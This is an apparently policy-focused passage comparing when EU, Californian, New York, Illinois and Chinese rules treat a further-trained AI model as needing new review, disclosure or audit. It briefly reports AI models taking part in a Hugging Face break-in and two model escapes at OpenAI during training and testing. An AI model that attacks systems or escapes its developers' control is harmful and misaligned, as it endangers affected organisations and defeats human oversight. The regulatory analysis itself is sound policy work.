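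The number of models is also growing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, cited an estimate by Epoch AI in March 2025 that the rules on systemic risk would cover only about 25 models. The lead drafters wrote the chapter assuming that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to deal with this by other means, such as raising the threshold. The exemption also helps by letting evaluators concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous.

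Light tests can also be enough for a weak model. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* gives the example of asking GPT-3 multiple-choice questions about biology. If it does badly enough, testers can conclude with little effort that it offers little help with synthetic biology beyond what the internet already provides. A good score is much weaker evidence of how much a model would help, because answering questions is only part of what a dangerous project requires.

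Critics have focused on the loss of outside scrutiny. CSET objects that companies have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, which makes it harder for the public to evaluate their safety practices. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos supports external evaluation because it addresses the old complaint that companies assess their own safety. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that independent evaluators bring a wider range of expertise and make people more willing to trust the results. Both arguments apply to the exemption because it removes external evaluation, although neither was made as an objection to it.

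This is a serious objection because the company itself decides whether its model qualifies. It chooses the benchmarks and, unlike a drug company with a comparability protocol, doesn't have to choose them before seeing the scores. A company that has misunderstood its model may wrongly conclude that the exemption applies, and the Code then doesn't require outside testing that could reveal the mistake.

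A better compromise might be to let an outside evaluator run a short test on each exempted model. This would cost much less than a full external evaluation, and the evaluator could choose some tasks that the company hadn't seen. The exemption matters less for companies that already use outside testers voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. It ranks Mistral, another signatory of the Code, last overall.

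### Use and oversight

A company can use the exemption without the AI Office's prior approval. It has to explain in its Model Report how both models meet the conditions, and the AI Office normally receives the report by the time the new model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to justify the exemption. An exempted model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office sees the full comparison.

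There seems to be no public example of a signatory using the exemption. This is only weak evidence that none has used it, because a company needn't publish a summary of an exempted model's report. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be a natural place to agree on what counts as a minor gain or a negligible error.

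The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Papadatos gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It isn't clear whether the AI Office has examined any claim to the exemption since then. To examine one, it can ask the company for detailed descriptions of its tests and for a large random sample of the model's answers. It could then check whether the benchmarks could show a difference between the two models.

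## Laws that decide when a changed model needs a new review

The European Union's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models lets a company compare a new model with an old one, but someone first has to decide whether the changed model counts as new. Developers often keep training their models after release, sometimes without changing the name. The EU, three American states and China each have rules on when such a change creates new duties.

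Suppose a large American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations and releases it in March. In June, the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to make the model better at long programming tasks. The extra training uses only about 7% as many operations as the original, but it could change both the model's hacking skill and its behavior.

### The European Union: it depends who makes the change

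The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July 2025 on how it interprets the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, anything the original developer does after the first large training run, including further training, is "part of the same model's lifecycle, never a new model". So the June version is legally the same model that the developer released in March. Even a much stronger version with a new name might count as the same model if the developer built it from the same initial run, as OpenAI hopes to do with later members of the GPT-6 family.

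According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers, the companies that put models on the market, must keep technical documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle, including after a change. Those that signed the Code of Practice may also have to update their Model Report. Older models have a grace period until 2 August 2027. If retraining never creates a new model, a developer could argue that this grace period also covers a greatly improved version of an old one.

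The answer changes if another company does the June training, for instance on an openly published copy. According to the European Commission, that company becomes a provider if its changes take more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes this threshold as an indication of the real test: whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One third of the original training is 10^26 operations, five times what the June training used, so the company would probably not become a provider.

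That calculation requires the company to know how much computation the original took. If it can't be expected to know or estimate this, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead one third of 10^25 operations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The June training used six times that amount. The same training could therefore make a company a provider only if it didn't know how much computation the original took.

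A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

A short round of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior without reaching the one-third threshold or Anthropic's old fourfold limit. The Commission's FAQ also gives no rule for adding up successive changes, so two modifications of 20% each might never reach the threshold. The one-third rule was meant to determine which company is responsible for a model, and staying below it doesn't show that old safety results still hold.

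The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which can now impose fines, bases its enforcement on them.

### California and New York: the developer defines a substantial change

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and its main duties have applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the definition on the California Department of Technology's website, that total includes the original training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore become a frontier model if its developer added the June training. Without this rule, a developer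 could avoid the law by dividing its training into stages.

The law treats a company that only modifies someone else's model more leniently than EU law does. The company would apparently count as a frontier developer only if it used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations itself.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

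The section doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". In the example, the developer's own criterion therefore determines whether the June version needs a report. Outsiders could check that decision if the developer set a limit on extra computation and disclosed the amount it used, but not if it left the decision to an internal committee. A developer could also borrow from the changed product rule for aircraft, under which a change is significant if the assumptions behind the earlier approval no longer hold.

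The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework by up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. But a vague criterion is hard to break, and a developer may change its criterion if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It could loosen the criterion, release the June version without a report, and publish the new wording up to a month later.

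Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so outside groups can publicise an alleged violation but can't bring the case themselves. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the company's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

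Even when the developer must produce a report, the law doesn't clearly require it to repeat its tests. The developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework allows the March results to cover the June version, the summary could presumably rely on them. The developer would have to be open about this, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Presenting the March results as tests of the June version would probably break that rule. California could make this reuse easier to spot by requiring each summary to name the version the developer tested.

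New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes as "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, large developers must also explain how they apply this trigger. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

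New York's act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement it, and the office could perhaps use this power to set one definition of "substantially modified" for every developer. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but "substantially modified" isn't among the terms it has to review.

### Illinois: an audit every year

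Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in 2026. Like the other two states' laws, it requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model. It also requires large developers to hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

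Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

A developer can't avoid a yearly audit by deciding that a change was minor, but the audit may come long after the change. If the auditor finished in May, the June version could be in use for eleven months before the next audit. A developer that released a model every six weeks would release eight or nine between audits, and might withdraw some of them before an auditor arrived.

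Auditors also check whether the developer complied with the act, not whether each model is safe. They could confirm that the developer had correctly applied its criterion for a substantial modification even if the criterion was bad. Still, the audit would be a real improvement on California's system, in which outsiders may never learn how a developer applied its criterion to the changes it didn't report.

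Illinois has another deadline that doesn't depend on a release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. California has a similar rule. If the developer kept the June version for its own staff, one of these summaries could be the first notice a state received of the change.

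No Illinois audit is due in December 2026. The act's other duties have probably not begun either, since Illinois laws passed in the spring normally take effect the following January unless they set another date.

### How long an outside verification lasts

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two more laws, both about AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to prepare, by 1 January 2028, the procedures and criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only those on the register may sell or conduct audits of a company's controls for complying with state law.

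These laws don't require a developer to hire anyone. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out making verification a condition of developing or deploying a model. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

Neither law specifies how long an audit or verification lasts, or what change to the model would end it. Under an earlier version of SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if the model was certified at the time of the injury. The court might then have had to decide whether a certificate issued in March covered the June version. Under the law as passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can still consider how much the model changed after the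 audit, but the developer's defence no longer depends on whether the audit covers the changed model.

Legislators also changed what auditors examine. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had them assess whether a model met minimum requirements in areas such as safety and reliability. The final version has them assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. These audits go out of date more slowly, because a company may use the same approval procedure for the March and June versions of a model, but they reveal less about whether the June version is safe.

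*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the auditor to sign and date a statement in the audit report, so readers should at least be able to tell how old the report is. The auditor must also describe the audit's scope and list any important gaps in the evidence or access. The law doesn't expressly require the auditor to identify the model version, although it would fit naturally in the description of scope.

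SB 813 does encourage one form of reuse, since the agency should, where practicable, accept audits that a company has prepared to meet substantially similar requirements. An audit for Illinois might then count in California too. This would avoid auditing the same thing twice in the same year, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether last year's audit applies to this year's model.

Frequent outside checks could be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. At that price, checking a new version every six weeks would cost about $3.5 million a year, excluding staff. An ordinary check should cost much less than investigating a large attack, and a large developer could afford even $3.5 million. Finding enough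 qualified people would probably be harder. METR's investigation also raises a question of independence, because the model it used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

### China: filing a model and registering an application

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and its provincial offices review a model before the public can use it. The procedure is officially a filing rather than a licence, but it comes closer to requiring permission than the other systems described here.

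A company that builds an application directly on an already filed model can use a simpler registration with the provincial office. For example, a travel company might add a chatbot that sends customers' questions to a filed model. The company can rely on the original developer's filing because it is using the same model, whereas the EU's exemption depends on showing that two different models are alike. If the travel company retrained the model, it would no longer be using the one on file and would probably need its own filing.

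The original developer also has duties when it changes a filed model. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires it to keep its algorithm filing up to date, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms allow ten working days for this after the filed details change. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 for these assessments, also tells providers to reassess security themselves after an "important" update or upgrade, but it sets no numerical threshold for "important". The June training would probably qualify because it is meant to give the model new ability, but it is less clear when the regulator would review the model again.

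TC260-003 is more precise about the tests. The provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A provider could easily repeat this after every update. But the questions mainly test whether answers include content such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and violations of privacy, so the June version could get the same score as the March version while being much better at breaking into computers.

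### The June training under each system

| System | If the original developer does the training | If another company does it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Same model, with continuing duties to update documents and manage risk | Probably not a provider, unless it can't know or estimate the original computation | Guidelines not binding, but the Commission can enforce the Act |
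| California, SB 53 | Report at release if the developer's own criterion is met | Not a frontier developer on this training alone | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Probably same as California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Report at release if substantially modified, and the yearly audit in any case | Probably same as California | Audits from 2028 |
| China, filing system | Probably a new self-assessment, and an updated filing if the details changed | Probably its own filing before offering the model to the public | In force |

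Outside China, none of these laws requires the developer to get government permission before releasing the June version. In California, the developer can publish its report when it releases the model, and SB 53 doesn't itself forbid releasing a model that the report shows to be dangerous. The developer's framework might forbid it, and the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes that framework and can revise it.

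The state reports also come too late to prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the two escapes at OpenAI. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that on 22 August 2026, between the two escapes, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to monitoring models during training and evaluation. If a state wanted to review the June training before it began, it would have to rely largely on results from the March version, because the June version wouldn't exist yet.
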